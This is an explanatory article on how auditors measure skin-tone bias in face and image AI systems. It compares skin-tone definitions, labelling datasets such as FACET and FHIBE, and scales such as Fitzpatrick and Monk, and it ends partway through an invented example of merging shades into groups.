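# Measuring skin-tone bias in image-based AI: why it is harder than measuring gender or age bias

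## What a skin-tone audit measures

Image-based AI is software that takes in or produces pictures. It includes face-recognition systems, programs that estimate a person's age or gender from a photograph, skin-disease classifiers, and image generators. These systems often work better for some people than for others, and since about 2018 researchers have tested many of them for differences between people with lighter and darker skin. These tests, usually called bias audits, follow the method of older audits by gender and age, but skin tone is hard to record because an auditor must first decide what the term refers to.

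Skin-tone audits use *disaggregated evaluation*, which means assessing a system's performance separately for each group of people and reporting the figures side by side. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the need for this with a test set of 100 entries, 90 for people in group A and 10 for people in group B. If a system gets every A right and every B wrong, its overall accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy is 100% for group A and zero for group B. The difference between the two groups' figures, here 100 percentage points, is the *measured gap*. An auditor can compute a gap for accuracy, error rate, recall (the share of true cases that the system catches) or any other performance figure, and the same system can have a wide gap on one and a narrow gap on another.

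A gap in measured performance between groups does not show what caused it. When the US standards agency NIST tested commercial face recognition in 2019, it found more missed matches for Asian faces than for Black or white ones. But the groups also differed in how much time had passed between the two photographs of each person, a caveat from NIST that Barocas and colleagues repeat. Even a well-built system can show a gap. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor will generally score differently in groups whose circumstances differ. For example, if a skin-disease classifier catches the same share of cases in two groups and raises false alarms for the same share of healthy people, a larger share of its alarms will still be false in the group where the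 disease is rarer.

Equal scores can also be misleading. If an auditor tests face identification only on pictures in which the software has already found a face, the audit leaves out everyone whose face the software missed.

### Gender Shades

According to Barocas and colleagues, researchers were already comparing face-recognition results by race, gender and age in the early 2000s. Skin tone came later, with an influential audit called *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). *Gender Shades* tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a face as male or female. The existing face sets were unsuitable because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland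 and Sweden.

Race labels have two drawbacks in an audit of image-based AI. People in one racial category can look very different from each other, so testing a system on light-skinned Black Americans would reveal little about how it performs on dark-skinned Black Americans. Racial categories also vary between countries and change over time. Skin type seems a more precise visual label, and a relevant one, because default camera settings tend to expose light skin better than dark skin.

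A dermatologist gave each portrait one of the six Fitzpatrick types, a medical classification of how skin reacts to sun. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", to allow for labels that were one step off. After the merger a one-step slip matters only at the border between III and IV. By picking countries whose majorities sit at opposite ends of the scale, they also made the two halves more distinct. These were the error rates, in percent:

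| Program (April–May 2017) | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Overall error rates ranged from 6.3% to 12.1%, which hid most of the differences between groups. Splitting the results by skin type alone gave gaps of 11.8 to 19.2 percentage points, and splitting them by gender alone gave gaps of 8.1 to 20.6. Neither split would have revealed that Face++ did about equally well on darker and lighter men, and that its whole skin-type gap came from errors on women. Buolamwini and Gebru cautioned that skin tone itself might not fully explain the errors, because darker skin might go together with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

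The figures describe three products as they stood in the spring of 2017 and are now out of date. Follow-up work found that the companies had acted on the disparities. Many later papers copied the use of skin type, often loosely. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that labelled skin tone and found only nine that described the labelling in detail, analysed its uncertainty and reported how many people of each tone they had. A significant number treated skin tone and race as more or less the same thing.

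### Three meanings of "skin tone"

Even with race set aside, the phrase covers at least three quantities.

*Skin reflectance* is the share of light that skin reflects, measured on the body with a calibrated instrument. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, used a hand-held colormeter. It lights a few square millimetres of skin with its own white diodes, so the room's lighting doesn't affect the reading.

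*Apparent skin colour* is the colour of the skin pixels in a particular image. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) prefer it for audits of vision models because it is the colour a model receives.

*Perceived skin tone* is the tone that a human observer assigns to the person shown. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) uses this meaning because people treat others differently depending on the skin tone they perceive. It cites research linking perceived tone to wages, schooling and health in the United States. The observer has to judge the person's own tone, allowing for the lighting, and even experts differ on what that involves. In a pilot study, photographers judged tone roughly as Schumann and colleagues intended, while dermatologists tended to estimate the tone of the skin hidden under the clothes.

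Researchers usually express both reflectance and pixel colour in CIELAB, a colour space that the international standards body for lighting and colour introduced in 1976 to follow human colour vision. It describes each colour with three numbers: L\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white; a\* runs from green (negative) to red (positive); and b\* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Skin has positive a\* and b\* values, and people differ most visibly in L\*, which ranged from about 30 to about 70 among the roughly 1,750 volunteers in one of Cook and colleagues' experiments. The straight-line distance between two colours in the space measures how different they are. Readings from the left and right sides of the same person's face were 3.5 units apart on average.

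The differences between the three meanings become clear when the same person is photographed more than once. For example, a woman might be photographed in the shade of a building in April, in full sunlight a minute later, and in the same shade in September after a summer outdoors.

Her skin is the same in both April pictures, and a colormeter would give the same reading, but her skin pixels are much lighter in the sunlit one. Her perceived tone should stay about the same if observers allow for the light, and some evidence suggests they do. Cook and colleagues showed raters pictures of the same faces from different cameras. One camera's pictures were 21.7 L\* units darker than another's, yet ratings on the Monk Skin Tone scale (a ten-shade palette that Google released in 2022) shifted only as much as they would have for a real difference in skin lightness of 2.4 units. The experiment varied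 the camera, not the weather, so it applies to sunlight only by analogy.

By September the sun has tanned her face. Its reflectance has dropped, its pixels have darkened, and most observers would probably pick a darker shade. There are now two defensible values for her skin's reflectance, one for its tanned colour and one for its innate colour. *Results of longitudinal Nutri-D study* (2023), which compared people in winter and summer, measured tanned colour on the outer arm and innate colour on the inner upper arm. An auditor of face images can measure only the tanned colour. To avoid such changes, Schumann and colleagues photographed each person in their reference set within a four-hour period.

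| | From shade to sunlight | From April to September |
|---|---|---|
| Skin reflectance (face) | same | darker |
| Apparent skin colour | lighter | darker |
| Perceived skin tone | nearly the same | probably darker |
| Race | same | same |
| Sensitivity to sun | same | same |

The woman's race is constant throughout, so it is distinct from all three meanings. Across a population, race and reflectance are correlated, but only loosely. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) reports colormeter readings from 345 Black and White volunteers in Maryland. A single cut-off on lightness would have put about one in ten of them in the wrong racial group.

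Perceived tone is harder to separate from race than reflectance or pixel values are. Raters in the camera experiment gave Black people's faces Monk shades about two steps darker than White people's faces of the same measured lightness. The experiment used only eight faces, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it held for raters of every race. Barocas and colleagues class skin tone, like hairstyle, as an observable property, and race and gender as social constructs. That classification fits reflectance and pixel values but is too simple for perceived tone, since Barrett and colleagues seem right that the label still carries social meaning.

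Sensitivity to sun is also distinct from skin colour, though the Fitzpatrick types have mixed the two for decades. *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* (2018) explains that types I to IV are based on how a person burns and tans after the first unprotected exposure of early summer, whereas types V and VI, which were added later, are based on pigmentation or ethnic origin. Howard and colleagues asked their volunteers the standard question about burning and tanning and compared the answers with the colormeter readings. Within each race group, the rank correlation was only 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

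By these definitions, *Gender Shades* grouped its parliamentarians by perceived skin tone, using labels that dermatologists had created to classify something else. Buolamwini and Gebru disclosed that they estimated these labels from images, without the usual instrument or questionnaire.

The right meaning of skin tone for an audit depends on the claim the audit is meant to support. The maker of a pulse oximeter, the finger clip that reads blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, needs reflectance. Someone testing whether a face detector works on dark pixels can use apparent colour, but this will count a pale man in deep shade as dark-skinned. Reflectance cannot be used for image generators, because the people in the pictures have no skin to measure.

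### What auditors can check the labels against

An auditor can determine age from a date of birth and can ask people their gender. Barocas and colleagues point out that official documents sometimes conflict with the gender a person identifies with, but the person's own answer can settle the matter, at least when the auditor can reach them.

Skin tone has no record comparable to those for age and gender. Birth certificates don't state it, and hospitals mostly don't record it, even though they have a practical reason to know it. *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* (2025) describes clinicians using race and ethnicity as a misleading substitute because routine care includes no systematic measurement of pigmentation.

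Self-reports work less well for skin tone than for gender, and they are a poor standard for checking other labels. In the first of their two experiments, Cook and colleagues had volunteers match their own skin to a palette on a tablet, then compared the answers with colormeter readings. White volunteers chose Monk shades about 1.2 steps lighter than Black volunteers with the same measured lightness and hue. Showing the palette on a white background instead of a grey one made the answers 0.7 of a step lighter on average.

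Self-ratings also disagree with observers' ratings. Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, compared 90 surgical patients' ratings of their own skin with those of three annotators who saw photographs of their faces. The patients tended to choose shades towards the ends of the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales, and the annotators chose shades towards the middle. The patients had neither a mirror nor a photograph, so they and the annotators were probably judging different areas of skin. Some of this pattern would also arise anyway, because an observer who disagrees with a patient who chose the lightest shade can only choose a darker one. The disagreement doesn't show whose ratings were wrong.

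Some studies do find that people's ratings of their own skin tone track instrument readings. *Validity of a Self-Assessment Skin Tone Palette Compared to a Colorimeter* (2023) cites a study of college-age people in Philadelphia whose ratings of their own untanned skin correlated at −0.70 with measured lightness (negative because higher ratings meant darker skin). Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) report stronger correlations in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*. Among their 52 participants, self-reported Fitzpatrick type correlated at 0.95 with the experimenter's judgement and at −0.82 and −0.88 with readings from two instruments. However, they had recruited extra people with very light and very dark skin, which can produce high correlations even when the ratings are rough. People can evidently classify their own skin as light, medium or dark, but it is much less clear whether they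 can place themselves on the correct side of a particular cutoff, as an audit by group requires.

Instruments do not settle a person's skin tone either. The two devices in the same experiment ranked people almost identically, with a correlation of 0.91, but one read about 36 degrees lower than the other on average on the individual typology angle, a measure of skin colour computed from L\* and b\* in which higher values mean lighter skin. That device gave one participant who reported the lightest Fitzpatrick type a reading that corresponds to the darkest. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues conclude that the field has no standard or ground-truth method. A reading can therefore serve as a reference for skin tone only if it is reported with the name of the device and the spot on the body.

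Gender and age lose some of their advantage over skin tone when an auditor has only photographs. Someone who looks at a face and writes "woman" or "about 40" is recording perceived gender and apparent age, which are observers' judgements, just as perceived skin tone is. *Gender Shades* took gender from names, titles and the look of the portrait. Auditors can get better reference values for gender and age only if they can go back to the people in the pictures, and even then skin tone tends to be handled differently. Participants in Casual Conversations, a face dataset, gave their own age and gender, but Schumann and colleagues note that outside annotators labelled their skin tone.

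## Labelling the same people for gender, age and skin tone

Datasets that label the same people for gender, age and skin tone offer one way to test whether skin tone is harder to label. Meta released two in 2023. In *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), annotators judged all three attributes from photographs. In *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023), people reported their own age and gender, and annotators labelled their skin tone. Sony's FHIBE (Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark) followed in November 2025, in the *Nature* paper *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025). People in this dataset reported all three attributes themselves.

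| Dataset | Size | Gender | Age | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | 31,702 photographs | one annotator's view of gender presentation | one annotator's choice of three bands | three annotators, Monk scale |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 26,467 videos | self-reported | self-reported | trained annotators, Fitzpatrick and Monk scales |
| FHIBE | 10,318 photographs | self-reported pronouns | self-reported, in years | self-reported, six colour swatches |

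### How FACET's annotators worked

FACET covers about 50,000 people. Its pictures show whole scenes, not cropped faces, because it is meant to test software that finds people or recognises what they are doing. Gustafson and colleagues picked the photographs from an existing Meta collection to include 52 kinds of person, such as nurses, guitarists and motorcyclists. They could not ask these people anything, so they hired annotators in countries including Colombia, Egypt, Kenya and the Philippines.

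One annotator labelled a person's gender presentation as more stereotypically male, more stereotypically female, or outside the gender binary. In the same pass, the annotator put the person into one of three age bands: under 25, 25 to 65, or over 65.

Three annotators labelled each person's skin tone in a separate stage. Each annotator chose at least two neighbouring shades on the Monk Skin Tone (MST) scale. Meta published the number of votes for each shade instead of a single final label. In one example, a guitarist has one vote for MST 3, two for MST 4, three for MST 5 and one for MST 6. Gustafson and colleagues say they used this approach because lighting changes how skin looks and annotators' own skin tone can affect how they see other people's.

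FACET expected skin-tone labels to vary a lot between annotators, and it collected repeat labels only for that attribute. It therefore can't show whether annotators would have disagreed less about gender or age.

### What the "unknown" labels prove

Annotators could mark any attribute as "cannot be determined". They marked gender presentation this way for 11% of people, age for 21% and skin tone for 37%. The rate for skin tone was more than three times the rate for gender presentation, but part of the difference may come from the procedure.

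The published skin-tone labels add up the answers of three annotators. Annotators were also told to mark both the likely shades and "cannot be determined" when someone's skin tone was too hard to judge. So the 37% may include people whose skin tone only one of the three annotators could not judge.

If the 37% includes everyone whom at least one of the three annotators marked "cannot be determined", the rate for a single annotator was lower. Suppose each annotator could not judge 14% of people, independently of the other two. All three would then label 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86, or about 64% of people, leaving 36% with at least one "cannot be determined". A rate of 14% would put skin tone between gender and age. In practice, all three annotators would probably struggle with the same distant or blurred figures, so the true rate was likely higher than 14%, but it could still have been close to the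 rate for age. If the 37% includes only people whom none of the annotators could judge, the rate for a single annotator was at least 37%.

Labelling also depends on what the photographs show. Clothes, build and hair can suggest a person's gender from a distance or from behind, but an annotator can't judge skin tone without seeing some skin in reasonable light. Annotators marked 15% of the people in FACET as only minimally visible, and 22% as dimly lit. They couldn't determine hair colour for 40% of people or hair type for 45%, even though a single annotator judged these. This is probably partly because hair was hidden, since 29% of the people wear a cap, rather than because hair colour is a difficult concept.

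The same effect appears across different kinds of people in the dataset. About 23% of FACET's 1,468 motorcyclists have no gender label, presumably because helmets and jackets hide so much, compared with 6% of its 1,279 guitarists. Skin-tone labels are also scarcer for motorcyclists. Each group's most common shade has votes for 66% of the guitarists but only 40% of the motorcyclists.

Skin tone is much easier to label in Casual Conversations v2, where participants mostly sit indoors and talk to a camera. Porgali and colleagues report that annotators had medium or high confidence in more than 90% of their skin-tone labels. Annotators can be confident and wrong, but the figure suggests that FACET's 37% reflects the difficulty of street scenes and sports photographs as much as the difficulty of labelling skin tone.

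Whatever the reason for the missing labels, an auditor has to leave people without a skin-tone label out of the comparison between skin tones. These are probably the small, covered or badly lit figures that software is also most likely to get wrong. The audit can therefore miss a gap in accuracy that exists mainly in difficult pictures.

### Detection rates by shade, gender and age

Gustafson and colleagues used FACET to test Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector from 2015 that draws a box around each person it finds. To score a box, they divided the area it shares with a hand-drawn box by the total area that the two boxes cover. In the table below, a person counts as found on the loose test if the score is at least 0.5, and on the strict test if it is at least 0.75.

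| Group | Share of people (%) | Found, loose test (%) | Found, strict test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MST 1 | 10 | 98.4 | 85.0 |
| MST 2 | 41 | 98.3 | 84.0 |
| MST 3 | 53 | 98.3 | 83.5 |
| MST 4 | 54 | 98.1 | 83.0 |
| MST 5 | 44 | 98.2 | 82.6 |
| MST 6 | 33 | 98.3 | 82.5 |
| MST 7 | 18 | 98.2 | 82.2 |
| MST 8 | 10 | 98.0 | 82.5 |
| MST 9 | 6 | 97.3 | 81.1 |
| MST 10 | 3 | 96.5 | 80.4 |
| More stereotypically male | 67 | 97.8 | 83.1 |
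| More stereotypically female | 21 | 97.9 | 80.7 |
| Outside the gender binary | under 1 | 97.9 | 76.8 |
| Under 25 | 18 | 98.3 | 82.6 |
| 25 to 65 | 55 | 98.0 | 83.1 |
| Over 65 | 5 | 98.5 | 84.5 |

On the strict test, the gap between MST 1 and MST 10 is 4.6 percentage points. The gap is 2.4 points between male and female presentation, and 1.9 points between the youngest and oldest bands, in favour of older people. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the two ends of a ten-step scale usually differ more than two or three broad groups do. The gap between MST 2 and MST 9 is only 2.9 points.

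Skin tone differs more clearly from gender and age on the loose test. The detector missed 1.5% to 2.2% of people in each gender and age group. It missed 3.5% of those with votes for MST 10, more than twice the 1.6% it missed at MST 1. So the gender gap came from boxes that fitted women less well, whereas the detector was also more likely to miss people with the darkest skin altogether. DETR, a detector from 2020, did better, missing 1.8% at MST 10 and 1.0% at MST 1. Both models are old, and these figures don't measure how current ones perform.

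The rows for shades overlap, which blurs the gradient. The guitarist with votes from MST 3 to MST 6 counts in four rows, so one missed detection lowers all four figures. The overlap is also why the shares for the ten shades add up to 272%, while nearly everyone has just one gender label and one age label.

The overlap is easiest to see at the dark end, where everyone in the MST 10 row should also be in the MST 9 row because annotators had to choose at least two neighbouring shades. The supplementary tables to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* list 1,245 people with votes for MST 10 and 2,817 with votes for MST 9, so about 44% of the MST 9 row also belongs to MST 10. Without those people, the strict figure for MST 9 would rise from 81.1% to about 81.7%, and the gap between the two shades would grow from 0.7 points to about 1.3.

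Multiple votes may also have caused an error in Sony's results for FACET. Xiang and colleagues tested Mask2Former, a model that traces people's outlines, and reported average recall of 0.60 for female presentation and 0.63 for male presentation, but only 0.20 for MST 4. Of the people listed, 54% received votes for MST 4. For overall recall to be about 0.6, recall for everyone else would have to be above 1, which is impossible, so the shade figures must come from a different calculation than the gender figures.

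Gender and age gaps can be much larger than these when a model has to recognise what someone is doing. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, recognised women as dancers 21.7 points more often than men, and men as gardeners 16.4 points more often than women. Detic, a detector that searches for any category the user names, had an average recall of 45.4% for backpackers under 25 and 29.8% for those over 65. For trumpeters, its average recall was 22.8% for the youngest age group and 38.4% for the oldest. Gustafson and colleagues chose these examples because the gaps were large, so the examples are not typical. But they show that an attribute can be easier to label than skin tone and still have wider measured gaps.

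### Asking people about themselves

Casual Conversations v2 has 5,567 paid participants in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam. Porgali and colleagues asked participants about their age, gender, language and disabilities, but had annotators label their skin tone, as in the first Casual Conversations dataset. An audit that compares gender and skin-tone bias on either dataset therefore groups people by the gender they reported but by the skin tone annotators perceived.

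FHIBE's 1,981 participants come from 81 countries and areas. They reported their natural skin tone once and their apparent skin tone for each photograph, choosing from the same six colour swatches each time. Sony labels the swatches with Fitzpatrick types, although the question isn't about sunburn. The answer for each photograph is the person's own judgement of how their skin looks in it, so it measures something between perceived skin tone and the colour of the pixels.

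According to Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, quality checkers who disagreed with someone's answer about their apparent skin tone could add a label of their own, which made the disagreement visible. They could do this because they could see skin tone in the picture. Sony accepted the answers about age and pronouns because it had no way to validate them.

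Xiang and colleagues compared the labels from two data suppliers with those of in-house experts. Agreement was lowest for apparent skin tone, with scores of 0.53 and 0.48, where 1 is perfect. They also had two suppliers label the same 70 images, and the suppliers' agreement was 0.99 on age, 1.00 on pronouns and 0.55 on apparent skin tone.

This last comparison covers all three attributes on the same images, but it is not a fair test of skin tone, because age and pronouns are facts that participants reported rather than judgements from a photograph. Hair type and eye colour are better comparisons because they are also visible. The suppliers' agreement was 0.74 on hair type and at least 0.82 on eye colour. Because the procedure was much the same for skin tone, hair type and eye colour, this is stronger evidence than FACET's unknown rates that skin tone is unusually hard to label.

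FACET and FHIBE also give opposite results on skin tone. The supplementary tables give average recall for Faster R-CNN over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. On FACET, it was 0.81 for the lightest skin and 0.79 for the darkest, compared with 0.88 and 0.92 on FHIBE. Xiang and colleagues found that the detector did better when more of the body was visible. Among FHIBE pictures with many visible body landmarks, they found no statistically significant difference between skin tones.

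Gender results can reverse as well, so the reversal cannot be blamed on skin-tone labels alone. The same detector had higher recall for men than for women on both FACET and FHIBE. On MIAP, however, a set of gender and age labels for an older photo collection, its recall was 0.73 for feminine presentation and 0.71 for masculine presentation.

### Hidden errors in gender and age labels

The evidence that skin tone is harder to measure than gender or age comes partly from problems that are easy to see, such as unknown labels and disagreement between annotators, but errors in gender and age labels are often harder to notice.

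Annotators who have only a photograph can label only perceived gender, so Gustafson and colleagues labelled gender presentation. Labelling sex instead would be unreliable because, according to Sony's supplementary discussion, hormone treatment, facial surgery and natural variation can all make it hard to see. A person's pronouns may not match their appearance either.

FACET's 11% unknown rate shows only how often annotators felt unable to answer. If an annotator sees a short-haired woman and marks her as more stereotypically male, the unknown rate doesn't change. That label is reasonable if the audit measures how software treats people who look masculine, but it is an error if the audit measures how well the software works for women.

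Gender also has the smallest group in the dataset. Annotators judged only 95 people to present outside the gender binary, while 1,245 people have votes for MST 10, the darkest tone. In FHIBE, the lightest swatch is the rarest, with 533 images compared with 3,151 for the darkest.

Age has a correct answer, but FACET's age bands are so wide that large mistakes can go unnoticed. An annotator who takes a 30-year-old for 60 still chooses the right band. A one-year mistake can put a 24-year-old in the wrong band, but this can happen only at the two borders between bands. The Monk scale has nine borders, so annotators have far more chances to disagree. A fair comparison would use a similar number of groups for both attributes, such as ten age bands or three skin-tone bands.

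Wide age bands can also hide gaps in performance. FHIBE records age in years, and Xiang and colleagues used it to test a model that divides faces into parts such as eyes, hair and skin. The model's accuracy score was 0.83 for people aged 18 to 29, 0.81 for people in their forties and fifties, and 0.79 for those aged 60 and over. Much of the difference came from poor results on grey or white facial hair. FACET's middle band would put most of this decline into a single group.

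Self-reported labels are reliable only if the person reporting is the person in the picture. Sony removed 3,848 FHIBE images, in part because it suspected that some participants had submitted other people's photographs. Its suppliers paid more for hard-to-recruit groups, including older people, which gave participants a reason to lie about their age. Xiang and colleagues then searched by hand for 400 of the remaining participants and found pictures of 14 of them online. They removed these too, and estimated from the sample that about 3.5% of participants were suspect. Someone who submits a stranger's photograph has to make up the age and pronouns, and checking the picture may not reveal that they are false.

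## Choosing a scale and dividing it into groups

Before computing a gap between groups, an auditor has to choose a skin-tone scale and decide how to group its shades. Both choices can change the result. FACET's annotators chose from ten shades and FHIBE's participants chose from six swatches, so "the darkest group" covers different people in the two datasets. None of the three best-known scales was originally designed to test software.

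### The von Luschan, Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The Austrian anthropologist Felix von Luschan designed his chart of 36 opaque glass tiles in the late 1800s. A researcher compared the tiles with a person's skin, ideally where the sun doesn't reach, and wrote down the number of the closest match. Anthropologists used the numbers to sort populations into races. *The face as folded object*, an article on predicting people's appearance from DNA, describes an Italian geographer who reduced colour matches of this kind to five categories, from "very pale" to "very dark". Different researchers often gave the same person different numbers, and by the early 1950s most had switched to instruments that measure reflected light.

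The Harvard dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick created the Fitzpatrick scale in 1975 to choose starting doses of ultraviolet light for people with psoriasis. The two American trials of the treatment had 1,678 patients, according to *Colorimetric Scale for Skin of Color*. Choosing doses by hair and eye colour had given some patients too much, so Fitzpatrick asked how their skin reacted to the sun. *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies* explains that the questionnaire was for "persons with white skin" and ignored skin colour. The original scale had four types, and types V (brown skin) and VI (black skin) came later.

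The scale therefore has four types for white skin and two for all other skin. It also has no official colours, so annotators use charts that differ from one another. Its advantages are mostly practical. It is free, familiar and quick to use because it has only six options, and auditors can compare their results with older audits such as *Gender Shades*. *Unifying the spectrum* (Bernat, Bromberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates that researchers cite it about 150 times a year, more than any other scale in the review.

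Ellis Monk devised his ten-shade scale in 2019 for research on inequality. Google's *A closer look at the research* describes ten shades as a compromise, enough for people to find themselves on the scale but few enough for annotators to use. *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?* describes a survey of 2,214 people in the United States that compared the Monk scale with the Fitzpatrick scale and with the 40 shades of the make-up brand Fenty Beauty. Google reports that people felt better represented by the Monk scale than by the Fitzpatrick scale, and found it as inclusive as beauty-industry scales with many more shades.

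That is a good reason to use the Monk scale when asking people about themselves, but it is weaker evidence that these are the right ten shades for labelling photographs. Monk says the aim is "giving people something they can see themselves in." Cook and colleagues point out that the method for choosing the colours is not public. When Bernat and colleagues compared the shades with forehead readings from an archive of 2,113 people, only three of the ten matched well. The archive covers eight countries, none of them in Africa, so it may lack people who match the darkest shades. The mismatch at the light end is harder to explain, because the lightest Monk shade has an L\* value above 90, whereas the lightest of Cook and colleagues' volunteers measured about 70.

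### How many shades to use

A longer scale can reveal failures that a shorter one hides. If a system fails only on very dark skin, a two-group audit averages those failures with its results for medium-brown skin, which makes the problem look milder than it is. But the extra shades help only if annotators can tell neighbouring ones apart. Schumann and colleagues suggest that a 36-shade chart may be too fine, because it makes a difficult task more tiring and could reduce agreement and accuracy. Google calls reliable labelling on a 40-point scale almost impossible.

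The volunteers' skin spanned about 40 units of lightness (L\*). Six evenly spaced shades would divide that range into steps of 8 units, ten into steps of about 4.4, and 36 into steps of about 1.1. The two sides of a person's face differ by 3.5 units on average, counting redness and yellowness as well as lightness. Even if only part of that difference is in lightness, two annotators who looked at different cheeks could pick different shades from a 36-shade chart and both be right.

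Some evidence weakens the case for short scales. In *Best Practices for Measuring Skin Color in Surveys*, Gordon, Branigan and colleagues (2024) asked interviewers and 102 college students to choose from a 66-colour chart by the cosmetics company L'Oréal, which has eleven levels of lightness and six of redness to yellowness. They called the results promising. However, their raters sat across a desk from the person, in a grey room with carefully placed lamps, while annotators looking at street photographs have none of these advantages. Barrett and colleagues, who did use photographs, found that the type of scale had no significant effect on annotators' uncertainty, so shortening a scale may not increase agreement as much as its designers hope.

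A scale with more categories may not be much more precise. In *Raising the standard for skin tone labels*, Diamantidis, Ingvar and colleagues labelled 517 dermatology patients in the Netherlands on the ten-shade Monk scale and the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, and measured their skin colour with an instrument. Measured colour varied almost as much among people with the same Monk shade as among people with the same Fitzpatrick type, with standard deviations of 11.8 and 13.7 degrees on the individual typology angle.

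Ten shades seem the better choice for new labels because an auditor can merge them later, whereas splitting a broader category would require relabeling the images. Annotators will disagree by one shade more often, but this matters less if the published results use broader groups.

### From red to yellow

The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales run from light to dark. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong and colleagues argue that this single line misses a second way in which skin colours differ, from red to yellow. They measure it with the *hue angle*, which uses the two CIELAB colour axes and leaves out lightness:

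hue angle = arctan(b\*/a\*)

Skin with more yellow (b\*) relative to red (a\*) has a larger hue angle. For example, suppose two people's skin has the same lightness, L\* = 62. One has a\* = 14 and b\* = 16, which gives an angle of 49°. The other has a\* = 10 and b\* = 18, which gives 61°. The two are identical on a light-to-dark scale. Thong and colleagues call skin light if L\* is above 60 and yellow if the hue angle is above 55°, so they would put the first person in a light-red group and the second in a light-yellow one.

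The distinction between lightness and hue matters when collecting faces for a dataset. In a set of studio portraits, lightness alone separated White faces from Black ones, but Asian faces were about as light as many White and Latino faces and mostly yellower. A dataset balanced by lightness alone could therefore cover the whole range with White and Black people and leave everyone else out. Hue also complicates comparisons by age, because Asian skin tends to become darker and yellower over the years, and White skin darker and redder.

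Thong and colleagues measured the skin pixels in two popular face datasets and found that both had few people with dark, yellowish skin:

| Apparent skin colour | CelebAMask-HQ, 30,000 images (%) | FFHQ-Ageing, 70,000 images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Light and red | 47.0 | 52.8 |
| Light and yellow | 27.5 | 13.4 |
| Dark and red | 19.3 | 29.1 |
| Dark and yellow | 6.3 | 4.7 |

Two image generators that had learned from the FFHQ photographs produced nearly the same mix.

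Thong and colleagues also tested Twitter's old cropping program, which chose the part of a picture to show in a preview. They gave it 22,500 pictures, each with two faces, and recorded which face it kept. They then scored the faces as if each picture were a chess game between them. The scores implied that the program would keep a light face over a dark one 61% of the time and a red face over a yellow one 58% of the time. Light-red faces scored highest and dark-yellow faces lowest.

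In another experiment, they edited portraits to change either the lightness or the hue of the skin. Microsoft's smile detector correctly classified 80.8% of unsmiling faces before the edits, 76.4% when the skin was made lighter, and 69.8% when it was made redder. Gender classifiers were affected differently. Lighter skin cut the accuracy of Amazon's program on men from 94.8% to 90.7%, but changes in hue made almost no difference. The editing tool sometimes also altered the background or the direction of a person's gaze. It may have changed mouths or cheeks slightly too, which would affect a smile detector more than most programs, so the 11-point drop probably doesn't measure the effect of skin hue alone.

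These results are a good reason to check hue, at least in software tests that use pixel values. In simulated lighting changes, hue also varied less than lightness, which shifted by up to 6 units. But hue is less reliable under coloured light, since a warm lamp makes anyone's skin look yellower.

Some of the reasons not to add hue to every audit are practical. Annotators' labels contain very little information about hue. When Cook and colleagues had volunteers rate their own skin, going from the reddest to the yellowest person in the sample changed the Monk rating by little more than one step. Redness also varies more across the body than lightness does. Gordon and colleagues' instruments gave nearly the same redness when they measured one spot twice, but the cheek was considerably redder than the inner arm. Agreement between the two places was 0.06 for redness and 0.79 for lightness, where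 1 is perfect. Adding hue also makes small groups smaller. Dividing dark faces by hue leaves FFHQ-Ageing with about 3,300 dark-yellow images out of 70,000, and a smaller dataset might have only a few dozen.

Researchers have linked lighter and darker skin to differences in how people are treated, but Branigan, Nunez and colleagues (2023) note in *Variation in Skin Red and Yellow Undertone* that little is known about whether hue, or undertone, has similar effects. An audit concerned with discrimination therefore has a stronger reason to start with lightness, though an audit of a camera or face detector has less reason to measure lightness alone.

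### Moving the boundary by one shade

Once every person has a label, the auditor usually merges shades into two or three groups. The following example is invented. A program makes mistakes on 46 of 1,000 people, whom annotators have labelled on a ten-shade scale:

| Shade | People | Mistakes | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 150 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 150 | 3 | 2 |
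| 5 | 150 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 200 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 50 | 8 | 16 |
| 9 | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 6 | 30 |

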